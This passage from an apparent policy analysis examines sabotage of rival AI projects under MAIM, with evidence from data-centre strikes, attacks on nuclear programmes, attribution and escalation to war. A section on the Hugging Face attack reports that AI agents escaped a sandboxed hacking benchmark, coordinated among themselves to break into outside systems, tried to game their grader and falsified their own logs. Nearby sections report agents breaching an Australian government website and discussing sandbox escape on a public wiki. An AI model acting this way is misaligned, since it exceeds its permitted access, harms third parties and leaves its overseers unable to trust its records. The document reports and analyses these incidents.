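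At the end of April, AWS still listed 37 services in the Emirates as disrupted and expected recovery to take several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). Some customers' software was still running normally, but heise online's *After drone attack* reports that AWS suspended bills and advised all customers to move what they could to other regions. Also in April, disruption to a second group of data centres in Bahrain took the whole Bahrain region offline.

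In September AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three zones in the Emirates, because the damage exceeded what its spare capacity could absorb. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) adds that the next update on Bahrain is due in early 2027. So parts of the service were down for more than six months, with no date for their return.

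AWS's customers were affected much less than its buildings. Most customers in Bahrain had moved their work to other regions before April, and AWS helped others restart from backups, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026).

A frontier training site has the same kinds of halls, cooling plant and power equipment, so a similar strike could presumably put it out of action for months. Moving the work would be much harder than moving a bank's software, which needs relatively few machines and can run wherever there is room. A frontier training run needs many thousands of advanced chips working together, and few spare sites are that large. Saving the data would be easier, because the developer can keep copies of the weights in several countries. The developer would therefore probably lose a lot of computing time but very little completed training.

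A large AI company's most obvious spare capacity is the data centres that serve its customers. It could make customers wait and use the chips to finish the training run. To prevent this, a saboteur would also have to attack these commercial sites, which Hendrycks and colleagues hope states will learn to spare.

The attacks are also weak evidence of how well a great power could protect a site on its own territory. The Gulf is within easy range of Iranian drones, whereas an attack on Indiana or inland China would need far more capable weapons.

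### Delay and renewed effort in nuclear programmes

Attacks on nuclear programmes offer a longer record. Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, analysed 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime strikes delayed the target's programme, but only modestly. Wartime raids achieved less, because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were.

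The more encouraging result comes from very few cases. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, count only two peacetime strikes on nuclear facilities between 1941 and the time of writing. Israel carried out both, against Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a Syrian plant in 2007. Iraq and Syria had each concentrated their facilities in one place, and France refused to keep helping Iraq after the Osirak raid. A frontier AI training site is similarly concentrated and fairly easy to find, but a developer with many other sites and domestic suppliers would recover more easily than Iraq did.

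Even the effect of the Osirak raid is in dispute. Former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak said it had delayed Iraq by as much as 15 years, but Reiter (2005) argues in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* that it caused no substantial delay. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for a bomb, and French technicians and international inspectors would probably have noticed an attempt. Shortly after the raid, the US Congressional Research Service estimated that Iraq would most likely have needed 10 to 30 years to make enough plutonium for one warhead, even if it had evaded every inspection.

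After the raid on the Osirak reactor, Iraq's nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion, and became secret. Saddam Hussein released a leading physicist from prison and put him to work on a bomb. Iraq stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that the reactor was in ruins while the real work continued elsewhere.

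Braut-Hegghammer finds in *Revisiting Osirak* that Israel's raid forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but also triggered a new, secret weapons programme. A decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Reiter, by contrast, reports that Saddam had ordered his scientists to build one in 1979, before the raid. Iraq also spent most of the 1980s at war with Iran, which gave it another reason to want nuclear weapons, so the raid can't account for all of the programme's growth. Still, neither account supports the idea that the raid simply set Iraq back 15 years.

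Braut-Hegghammer suggests in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the nuclear programme is. A state that has barely started may decide that rebuilding isn't worth it. One that has already mastered the technology can rebuild sooner, and by then powerful people have a stake in continuing. The leading American and Chinese AI developers are clearly at the advanced end. Kreps and Fuhrmann likewise found that the successful strikes came well before a nuclear threat was imminent, which is also when an attack is hardest to justify legally. This favours acting against AI projects early, as Abecassis wants, over waiting for an intelligence recursion.

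### The strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, Israeli and American attacks did far more damage to Iran's nuclear programme than Stuxnet had. The attacks knocked out all of the nearly 22,000 centrifuges installed at Iran's three enrichment sites, according to a think tank's count reported in Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025).

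Estimates of how long the strikes delayed Iran's nuclear program ranged from months to many years. An early American intelligence report described by Fortune (2025) put the delay at a few months. The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program* records a Pentagon estimate of one to two years and an Israeli estimate of "many years". Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), thought that Iran could start enriching uranium again within months.

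American intelligence agencies later estimated that Iran would have needed three to six months to build a bomb before the strikes, and nine months to a year after them. The estimate had not changed by May 2026, after two months of a second war, according to the Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*. The American attacks in that war had focused on conventional forces, and some analysts thought that few major nuclear targets remained that would be easy to destroy.

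Destroying all the known centrifuges added only about six months to Iran's breakout time, largely because Iran still had its enriched uranium. The IAEA put the stockpile at about 440 kilograms, enough for ten bombs if enriched further. Saved weights would help an AI developer in much the same way. A developer that lost every chip but kept its latest model would need new hardware but would not have to repeat the training.

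The delay may be longer than the American estimate suggests. *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) reports that the Institute for Science and International Security found the strikes had badly disrupted the work of turning uranium into a usable weapon, partly by killing key personnel. David Albright, who runs the institute, accepts that "knowledge can't be bombed" but thinks practical know-how can be destroyed.

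Nobody outside Iran can say with confidence whether the strikes led Iran to renew its nuclear efforts. The Associated Press reports in *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026) that in June 2026 the IAEA could not tell how much enriched uranium Iran had, where it was, or whether enrichment had stopped. By November, inspectors still lacked access to almost all of Iran's declared sites. Weiss (2026) reports in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* that inspectors had not established the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran declared the day before the bombing began.

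Sabotage that slows a rival's AI project by six months may also drive the project into hiding, making the rival's next attempt much harder to detect. An initial estimate of the delay leaves out this drawback.

### Repeated attacks

A saboteur can attack repeatedly. If a developer loses two months in every six, a project that should take a year takes eighteen months. Six months is a long delay in a close race, provided the saboteur can keep finding ways in and its own projects aren't set back equally.

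Players in Abecassis's two tabletop exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, settled into a pattern in which sabotage slowed both sides. As of April 2025, he had not seen even missile strikes stop AI development in these exercises.

The exercises are better evidence of how people choose to act than of what the attacks would achieve. They can show that players find sabotage tempting, but someone has to decide how much damage each attack does, and a different ruling could have stopped a project. The nuclear record, which does not depend on such rulings, nevertheless supports the same conclusion. None of the best-known attacks on nuclear programmes clearly ended a determined state's effort by physical damage alone.

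### Burying, defending and dispersing a project

A government that expects sabotage can try to make its AI projects harder to damage. Hendrycks and colleagues say that above-ground data centres currently have no defence against hypersonic missiles, so a state intent on dominance might build one deep underground. They estimate that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction. A site that normally takes eighteen months would take 4.5 to 7.5 years, and a project that started digging now could be well behind the frontier when it opened.

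Building the world's largest computer underground would cost several hundred billion dollars in total, some of which the developer could otherwise have spent on chips. Cooling it would be difficult, and enlarging it later would be even harder. Insiders and hackers could still sabotage the project.

Burial seems to have protected only part of Iran's nuclear program. American bombs put the enrichment plant at Fordow out of action even though it lies deep inside a mountain. Eric Brewer, a former US intelligence analyst quoted by the Miami Herald, thinks the enriched uranium probably survived in underground sites that American weapons can't reach. Protecting a small, valuable stockpile by burying it costs much less than protecting a working factory that way. An AI developer can hide its weights for almost nothing, so burial would mainly protect the chips.

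Smaller data centres would be easier to bury. *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the Emirates began considering underground sites after the Iranian attacks. Kahn reports that Chris McGuire, a former White House technology official, suggested data centres in the Middle East might need missile defences. Such defences might stop a drone but would do much less against the best American, Chinese or Russian missiles. Fewer states could then attack a project, but it would still be vulnerable to the rivals that MAIM concerns.

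Better AI models can help saboteurs find flaws in a developer's software, but they can also help the developer repair those flaws first. The saboteur needs only one flaw that the developer has missed. But under MAIM the threatened state is usually the one ahead in AI, so it may have the better model and can use it on its own code before anyone else sees it. This advantage would not protect it from a disloyal employee. AI agents could also become a new kind of insider, since Colgan and colleagues report that some have acquired and used accounts unknown to their operators. If developers get better at blocking cyberattacks, rivals will have to choose between more violent sabotage and none.

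Spreading a training run over many sites may protect it better than building underground. Suppose a developer splits a 100-day run across ten equal sites, and the slower connections between them stretch it to 120 days. An attacker who destroys one site at the start lengthens the run to about 133 days, and would have to destroy five to double it to 240. A developer with only one site would have to stop after a single successful strike and look for somewhere else to train. Dispersal also makes training slower and more complicated even when nobody attacks.

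Hendrycks and colleagues think hardening projects against sabotage is prohibitively expensive, but they still want states to agree not to do it, because even rumours of a protected project could alarm a rival. If sabotage became less likely to work, the rival would also have to threaten greater punishment to deter the same project, which would make war more likely. A state that forgoes protection gives its rivals less reason to make such threats, but it has to trust that they will attack only dangerous projects.

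An agreement would work better against burying data centres than against dispersing them. A huge excavation is easy to spot and has few innocent explanations. But companies already build data centres in many places to be near cheap power and customers, so a rival could not easily tell whether a developer was spreading out to survive sabotage or just expanding its business.

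## Knowing who ran a project and who sabotaged it

Spreading a project over many sites makes it harder for outsiders to tell who is in charge. A state that threatens sabotage needs to know which company or government is responsible for a dangerous training run, because the threat has to reach someone who can stop the run. If the sabotage goes ahead, the victim has to work out whether it was attacked and by whom. Establishing who is responsible for a project or an attack is called attribution.

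### Who answers for a dangerous run

A saboteur that only wants to disable a run has to find the right chips, but it has little need to know who owns them. If it wants to punish the people responsible or bargain with them, it has to know who can order the run to stop, because a threat aimed at anyone else leaves the real owner free to carry on.

Ownership is often complicated. Amazon runs the large Indiana data centre for Anthropic, for example. If a developer rented chips in a third country, a strike on them would hit a state with no part in the project. A government might hide a project behind a private company, or not know what a company on its territory was doing. International law generally makes a government responsible for a company's conduct only if the government directed or controlled that conduct, though governments have some duty to stop people from using their territory to harm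 other states.

When an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, Australia's government blamed OpenAI. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained directly to Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, according to The Straits Times' *Australia PM Albanese says OpenAI agent breached government website in June*. But Australia is an American ally, and a Chinese leader might have held the American government responsible for the same break-in.

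### How governments attribute cyberattacks

Investigators start with technical traces, such as the attacker's code, servers, accounts and working hours. Intelligence agencies may add intercepted messages or reports from spies. This evidence is harder to fake, but governments are reluctant to publish it. Political leaders then decide whether the evidence is strong enough to support an accusation and whether making one would do any good.

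| Attack | Time until an official public finding | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures, 2014 | 25 days | The FBI concluded that North Korea was responsible |
| NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine in 2017 | Nearly 8 months | Britain's cyber security agency judged the Russian military "almost certainly" responsible |
| Winter Olympics, 2018 | 2 years and 8 months | American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers |
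| SolarWinds, a spying operation discovered in December 2020 | 4 months after discovery | The United States had "high confidence" that Russia's foreign intelligence service did it |

The Sony finding came quickly partly because, according to press reports, American intelligence had already broken into North Korean networks. Outside experts who saw only the published evidence were less convinced. In the Olympics case, the attackers planted code that resembled the work of North Korean hackers. Anonymous American officials blamed Russia about two weeks after the attack, long before prosecutors brought charges, so a government can reach a conclusion well before it announces one publicly.

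The investigation also can't start until someone notices the attack. The SolarWinds hackers sent out corrupted software updates for about nine months before anyone noticed.

### Secret sabotage as a message

Covert sabotage puts less pressure on the victim to retaliate, but a victim that mistakes it for a software fault learns nothing about its rival's red line.

The political scientist Austin Carson describes a way around this in *Secret Wars* (2018), which examines why governments so often keep quiet when they discover a rival's covert intervention. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American aircraft. American intelligence knew, partly because the pilots spoke Russian over the radio, but the US government did not publicise it because an angry public might have demanded a wider war. Carson and Keren Yarhi-Milo have also argued that covert action can show resolve. It uses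 resources and carries risks, so a rival that detects it has reason to believe the government behind it is serious.

For a saboteur who wants to send a warning, the best outcome is therefore that the victim's leaders know and the public does not.

| What the victim knows | What it learns | Pressure to retaliate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the failure looks like a fault | Nothing about the red line | None |
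| Someone sabotaged the run | The project is vulnerable, but not whose demand to meet | Some, with a risk of blaming the wrong rival |
| Its leaders know who did it and why | Where the line is, and that the rival will act | Moderate, because leaders can stay silent |
| The public knows too | The same | High |

The kind of silence Carson describes would be hard to keep after AI sabotage. In Korea, two governments controlled most of the evidence, but here the victim would often be a company, with customers to warn and employees who talk. For example, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced a break-in three days after the attack ended in July 2026.

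A saboteur could instead claim responsibility privately, through diplomats or intelligence officers. But another state could make the same claim to look stronger than it is. To prove its claim, the real saboteur might have to reveal details of the operation, which would help the victim close the gap in its defences.

### When MAIM needs attribution

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution if it deters by denial alone. In the earlier example, denial deterred a government once its chance of losing the project passed 40 per cent. Four rivals that each posed an independent 15 per cent risk would together pose a risk of about 48 per cent, which would deter the government even if it didn't know which of them was most likely to attack.

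However, Hendrycks and Khoja also want early sabotage to act as a warning, which requires the victim to recognise the sabotage, connect it with a particular activity, and have a fair idea who objects. Attribution also matters for assurance, because a developer that stops the offending work needs to know whose attacks should end. Otherwise, if attacks continue, it can't tell whether one rival has broken its word or another has different demands.

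Wildeford and Delaney worry that AI attacks may be untraceable, either through mimicry or because a swarm of agents has no clear operator. They also worry that fear of retaliation may deter the saboteur. These objections partly cancel out, because a victim can't easily retaliate against an attacker it can't identify.

An attack is rational if pkH > R, where H is the harm the project would do the rival and R is the harm from retaliation. If the victim has only a chance a of identifying the attacker and retaliating, the condition becomes pkH > aR. With p and k both at 0.5, H must exceed four times R when retaliation is certain, but only R when the chance of retaliation is one in four. Poor attribution therefore makes covert sabotage more likely, which strengthens MAIM's threat of denial.

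Wildeford and Delaney's point about attribution is strongest when sabotage is meant to warn or punish, or when a victim might retaliate on a guess. Hendrycks and Khoja's claim holds for a developer that simply fears losing its project. But the higher rungs of their escalation ladder involve threats to a rival's other assets, and a government making such a threat has to identify itself and explain why.

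### The attack on Hugging Face

Wildeford and Delaney's swarm without a clear operator became less hypothetical in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face although nobody had ordered them to. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability on a benchmark called ExploitGym, with some safeguards turned off. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but according to OpenAI's technical report, they began getting out on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

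Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to fool the software they thought would grade them. They recognised that the attack was outside their assignment but believed it would help the group.

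Hugging Face's investigators used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task that would usually take days. They could quickly reconstruct what the AI agents that carried out the attack had done, but finding out whose agents they were was much slower. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, states that the company did not know which model the attacker had used and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

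At first, OpenAI did not know who was responsible either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert on its internal systems led its security team to files that the agents had stored with another company. On 20 July the team found Hugging Face credentials in those files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face's own investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) publicly confirmed that its models were responsible.

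That was ten days after the main attack began, faster than any of the government findings in the table. But the company responsible was looking for the answer and wanted to help, while a state that had sabotaged a rival would do neither. The two companies were also on good terms, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he saw "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

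If the victim had been a Chinese laboratory and the Chinese government had asked about the attack on 17 July, OpenAI and the American government could both have sincerely but wrongly denied any part in it. OpenAI had missed earlier signs. On 27 June, its staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym test and decided the test did not need to stop.

Motive took longer to establish than identity. OpenAI first said that the models had been trying to steal the test answers. Five weeks later, METR concluded that the models had mainly been trying to learn how the grading worked. The difference hardly mattered to Hugging Face, but motive would matter a great deal to a government deciding whether an intrusion was espionage or preparation for sabotage.

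Records of what agents did can also be false. METR found falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, where an agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. The falsifications it saw were small tests aimed at fooling the grading software, not human investigators. But METR could not rule out subtler ones, and it relied heavily on AI tools that were often unreliable. A rival government would have good reason to distrust logs that the suspect's own agents could alter.

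### False names and late discoveries

Other agents left evidence that anyone could imitate. In September 2026, researchers described about 18,000 messages that agents had posted to a German wiki over six weeks. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers then searched for the same odd names and repeated phrases and found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites.

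In this case the self-identification was correct. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident, though only after Reuters had published the story. But a saboteur could easily give its agents similar names and phrases, and the originals are weaker evidence now that they are public. This supports Wildeford and Delaney's worry about mimicry.

The Australian break-in took much longer to come to light than the attack on Hugging Face. It happened on 18 June, and OpenAI discovered it 54 days later, on 11 August. The company then waited another 30 days before emailing a public mailbox, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. Australia's government therefore learned of the intrusion into its systems from the company responsible, 84 days after it happened.

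### RAND's exercise with an unknown attacker

RAND has tested how officials might respond to an attack of this kind before they know who is behind it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise that RAND ran four times, starting in spring 2025, with different players each time and about fifty in all. The players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council and recommended a response to the president.

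In the game's first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who did it. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents have spread through networks worldwide and are taking over factories for unknown reasons.

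The players wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed in the first turn:

- If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China.
- If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks.

They could not mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time. Fear of further attacks also made them favour more aggressive action, so it became harder to wait for better evidence just when a mistake would do the most damage.

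Some measures made sense no matter who was to blame. Players wanted to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They also asked for a private channel to China and for tools to quickly identify an AI agent's owner and show whether an attack was deliberate.

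The exercise is good evidence of how much officials' choices would depend on attribution, but not of how long attribution would take, because the designers supplied the answer after a week. About two-thirds of the players were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Nobody represented the Chinese government, so the exercise left out China's response to an American mobilisation or to a sudden request for help.

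### Convincing a rival that it was an accident

Yang and Zhang, in *防止一场人工智能世界大战* ("Preventing an AI world war"), think that the United States and China might learn restraint through repeated dealings, but that doubt about the intent behind an attack could also provoke retaliation or help deliberate attackers avoid blame. A state that had sabotaged a rival's training run could blame a runaway agent, and after the events of 2026 the excuse would be believable.

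Several experts therefore want a way for governments to explain such incidents quickly. In Channel 4 News' *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis*, Zilan Qian of the think tank GovAI calls for a channel that the United States or China could use to convince the other that its agents had acted on their own. American and Chinese officials have discussed a notification system. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a military hotline for AI incidents, but neither government has adopted the idea, according to BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation*.

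A hotline would let a government say that an attack was an accident, but a guilty government would say the same. Hugging Face had better reason to believe OpenAI, because the two companies could compare stolen credentials, a server name and a storage account. A government would have to offer similar evidence within hours or days, even if doing so exposed a developer's secrets and security failures. It could not do that if the developer took 54 days to discover what its agent had done, as in the Australian case.

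## How sabotage could lead to war

### Why a state might fight before it falls behind

Two governments could go to war over AI even if both knew who had sabotaged what. The political scientist James Fearon explained how in "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), and Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies his explanation to superintelligence.

Fearon asked why states go to war when fighting destroys things that both sides value, so both should prefer to settle. If one country has an 80 per cent chance of winning, the other could hand over about 80 per cent of what is at stake, and both would avoid the losses of fighting. Fearon gave two main reasons why states sometimes fail to make such a bargain. They may disagree about who would win, because each hides its weaknesses and exaggerates its strength. Or they may have a commitment problem, in which one side can't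 guarantee that it will keep the bargain later.

A rising state can promise not to exploit its future power, and may mean it, but nobody can hold it to the promise once it is stronger. Its declining rival may therefore prefer to fight while it still has a reasonable chance of winning. Robert Powell argued in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006) that the shift in power has to be large and fast to cause war this way. Otherwise, the rising state can concede enough now to compensate its rival for being weaker later.

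In a simple version of the argument, the declining state prefers war when

wT − c > N + q(T − N)

Here T is everything at stake, w is the declining state's chance of winning a war now, and c is the harm the war would do to it. N is the part of the stake that the two sides can divide before power shifts, and q is the share of the rest that the declining state could still get afterwards, when it is weaker. The right-hand side is the best peaceful offer it could get, which is all of N now plus the share q of the rest later.

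If T is 100, N is 10, w is 0.5 and c is 10, war is worth 40. A state that expects its later share to fall to 40 per cent should wait, because peace is worth 46. If it expects 10 per cent, peace is worth only 19 and it should fight. But if c were 40, war would be worth only 10, and peace would be better even for a state that expects its share to fall to 10 per cent.

Delaney thinks AI makes the commitment problem unusually severe. Other countries might accept a share of the wealth from superintelligence if they could trust the offer, but nobody could punish a country with a decisive strategic advantage for breaking its word. He puts the chance that a country would gain such an advantage if it alone had superintelligence above 50 per cent. One reader who had studied the question replied that the chance was below 10 per cent, because reliably disabling a rival's nuclear forces is so hard.

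Fearon now takes a similar view. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AGI is unlikely to give any state high confidence in a disarming first strike. The attacker could not rehearse the strike, and the defender could use decoys or move its weapons unpredictably. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop bombs smuggled in or placed near ports. A nuclear power could therefore still threaten nuclear war if another state tried to coerce it over something vital. In the formula, q would fall much less than Delaney fears.

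If Fearon is right, a government would have little reason to start a preventive war over AI, but it might still start one if it believed Delaney.

### Burdette and Demelash's framework

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a RAND working paper, examines what would lead a government to attack. It sets aside whether AGI is technically feasible and considers the political consequences if rapid progress continues. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the paper's four variables in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (2025).

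| Variable | What makes an attack more likely | How it applies to AI |
|---|---|---|
| The expected shift in power | Leaders expect it to be large, fast and lasting | AI that improves itself could cause such a shift, while AI that spreads slowly through the economy would leave rivals time to catch up |
| How well an attack would work | Force would stop the rival's rise | An attack does most damage if progress depends on a few large data centres, and less if developers have spare or protected ones |
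| What an attack would cost | The attacker expects to avoid a general war | Hacking looks cheap, but bombing a nuclear power does not |
| Whether conflict seems inevitable | Leaders expect the rival to attack or make extreme demands once it is stronger | Hostility between the United States and China increases this fear, and credible assurance would reduce it |

Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect these changes to come quickly and the first country with AGI to stay ahead. Even then, leaders would have to believe that force could stop their rival without causing a general war that might destroy them anyway. It is hard to hold all these beliefs at once, because a rival close to overwhelming power is also frightening to attack.

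*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It analyses three scenarios and judges that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's. The paper is a revised version, and the earlier one reached the same conclusions.

That fits poorly with MAIM, which is mostly about a lagging country attacking the leader. A state that already had AGI would know what the technology could do, and might have better weapons for stopping others from catching up. A lagging country would have to risk war based on a forecast of what AGI could do. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the most dangerous period could come after one country has won the race, when the loser's threat of sabotage has already failed to prevent it.

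Their low estimate is consistent with the 42 per cent chance of sabotage that Delaney's figures imply, because the 42 per cent includes covert attacks that might never lead to fighting.

Older power shifts also suggest that a declining state's decision to go to war depends heavily on the losses it expects from fighting. In *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?*, Lee examined twelve shifts among great powers between 1860 and 1945. In most of them, he could predict whether war would follow from the declining state's military strategy. States that planned to win by rapid manoeuvre tended to go to war, while those that expected a war of attrition let the shift pass peacefully. The sample is small, and none of the rising states had nuclear weapons. Still, sabotage may tempt a declining state for the same reason as a plan for a quick victory, because both seem to offer a way out with few losses.

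Leaders' beliefs about AI therefore affect the risk even if those beliefs are wrong. RAND ran a companion exercise, Two Moonshots, to the one about an unknown attacker. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response. This creates a dilemma, as Clark points out, because telling policymakers how powerful AI may become could also make them more willing to attack. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, RAND's Karl Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential to an anxious rival. President Trump did something close to overselling it in November 2026, when he told reporters that the United States was ahead of China in developing "super intelligence", according to WFTV's *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI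 data centers abroad*.

### How a limited attack could grow

Sabotage can start a war that the saboteur didn't want. Under the earlier condition, an attack is rational only if pkH, the harm the saboteur expects to prevent, exceeds R, the harm it expects in return. If H is 1,000 and p and k are both 0.5, the attack prevents an expected harm of 250. If a war would do the saboteur a harm of 5,000, a 5 per cent chance of starting one carries an expected harm of 250, which cancels the benefit.

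The victim's most obvious response is to sabotage the attacker's AI project. But an attacker that is losing the race might welcome that exchange, which Mueller compares to giving up a rook to take a queen. To deter such an attacker, the leading country would have to threaten something the attacker values more than its AI project. Retaliation is therefore likely to be harsher than the original attack, or at least to spread to other targets.

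Mueller notes that a government can make such a threat more credible by placing valuable sites near civilians, where an attack seems more likely to escalate. The remote data centres that Hendrycks and his co-authors want would make it less credible.

The victim may also misread the attacker's purpose. Hackers inside a data centre's power system might be there to spy, to interrupt one training run, or to prepare for war. During a crisis over Taiwan, American officials could easily mistake a blackout at an AI site for the start of an invasion. But Fearon finds one effect of cyberattacks mildly reassuring. If each side fears that the other has secretly broken into its military systems, neither can be confident that a complicated operation will work, so each has some reason not to begin one.

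Bad intelligence can lead a state to attack the wrong target, as well as to attack for the wrong reason. In May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had picked the building by mistake, believing it was a Yugoslav arms agency. Many people in China thought the attack was deliberate, and crowds besieged American diplomatic buildings. China suspended military contacts, and the United States apologised and later paid compensation. The two governments contained the crisis, even though China had every right to consider its embassy protected. But the United States had no reason to want the embassy destroyed, so its explanation was easier to believe than a claim of error would be after a strike on China's best AI laboratory.

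According to Mueller, there is strong historical evidence that wars don't start by accident. Leaders decide to fight, though a false alarm or a misplaced accusation can push them towards that decision. They still have time to ask for an explanation, unless they think waiting would be fatal.

#### Data centres that also serve armies

Damage to a commercial data centre can disrupt a country's armed forces. Since 2022 the Pentagon has bought cloud computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle under a shared contract. The Tony Blair Institute's *Iran's Attacks on Digital Infrastructure* says modern defence depends on the whole chain from chips and data centres to AI models and applications, so disruption at any point could weaken it. A saboteur who meant only to stop a training run might also disable software that an army uses to move supplies or analyse intelligence, and the army could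 reasonably conclude that someone was trying to blind it.

After Iran attacked Amazon's sites in March 2026, another attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai, and Iran then declared eighteen technology companies legitimate military targets. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* describes the campaign as a way for Iran to punish American companies and the regional organisations that kept data with them, and to warn that more attacks would follow if its demands were not met. These were acts of punishment within an existing war. A government that wanted its own sabotage to look narrow would have to convince the victim that it differed from attacks like Iran's.

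#### Nuclear threats in reply

Nuclear powers have deliberately left open how they would answer a severe non-nuclear attack. The 2018 American policy allowed for a nuclear response to attacks on civilian infrastructure, nuclear forces, or nuclear command systems. Russia's published 2020 policy allowed for one to attacks on government or military sites whose loss would disrupt its ability to respond with nuclear weapons. China, by contrast, says it will never use nuclear weapons first.

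A nuclear threat over one commercial data centre would be hard to believe. Mueller expects attacks below some level of damage to carry little risk of nuclear retaliation, but nobody can be sure in advance where that level is. Sabotage that stays well below it may not delay an AI project for long. Attacking many sites and the power grid that supplies them could cause a much longer delay, but would also come closer to the sort of attack that nuclear threats are meant to deter.

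### Why the United States left China's bomb alone

In the early 1960s, American officials considered whether to attack China's nuclear weapons programme before it succeeded. President Kennedy was so worried about a Chinese bomb that in July 1963 he told Averell Harriman, his envoy in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. The American military studied options including sabotage, raids by Chinese Nationalist forces from Taiwan, and air strikes.

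Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, argued in 1964 against attacking China's nuclear plants. He thought a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance of power much, because the United States would remain far stronger and China would probably be cautious. An attack might also miss some of the plants, since American intelligence could not be sure it had found them all. The United States would then have suffered the political damage of an attack without stopping the programme.

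On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than make an unprovoked attack. They left open the possibility of attacking the nuclear sites if war with China broke out for some other reason. China tested its first bomb a month later, on 16 October.

That August, American intelligence analysts had wrongly estimated that the test would probably not come before the end of the year. They had also expected the first bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium, so a raid on the plant where they thought China was making plutonium might not have prevented the test.

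Burdette and Demelash's variables explain the decision fairly well. Officials expected a modest shift in power, doubted that an attack would work, and recognized that it might have serious consequences. War with China turned out to be avoidable, and President Nixon visited Beijing less than eight years after the test. A government that expected a rival's AI to bring permanent domination would have a much stronger reason to attack than Lyndon Johnson did. But Kennedy had also feared the worst, and Johnson's advisers became calmer once they examined what a few bombs would allow China to do.

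### Whether the threat or the race is to blame

Rehman and colleagues warned in their reply to MAIM that the threat of sabotage could lead states to attack prematurely. Arnold's argument about poor visibility supports this warning, because a government that can't see how close its rival is may not dare to wait. Mazarr proposes that great powers rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threatening one another with preventive war.

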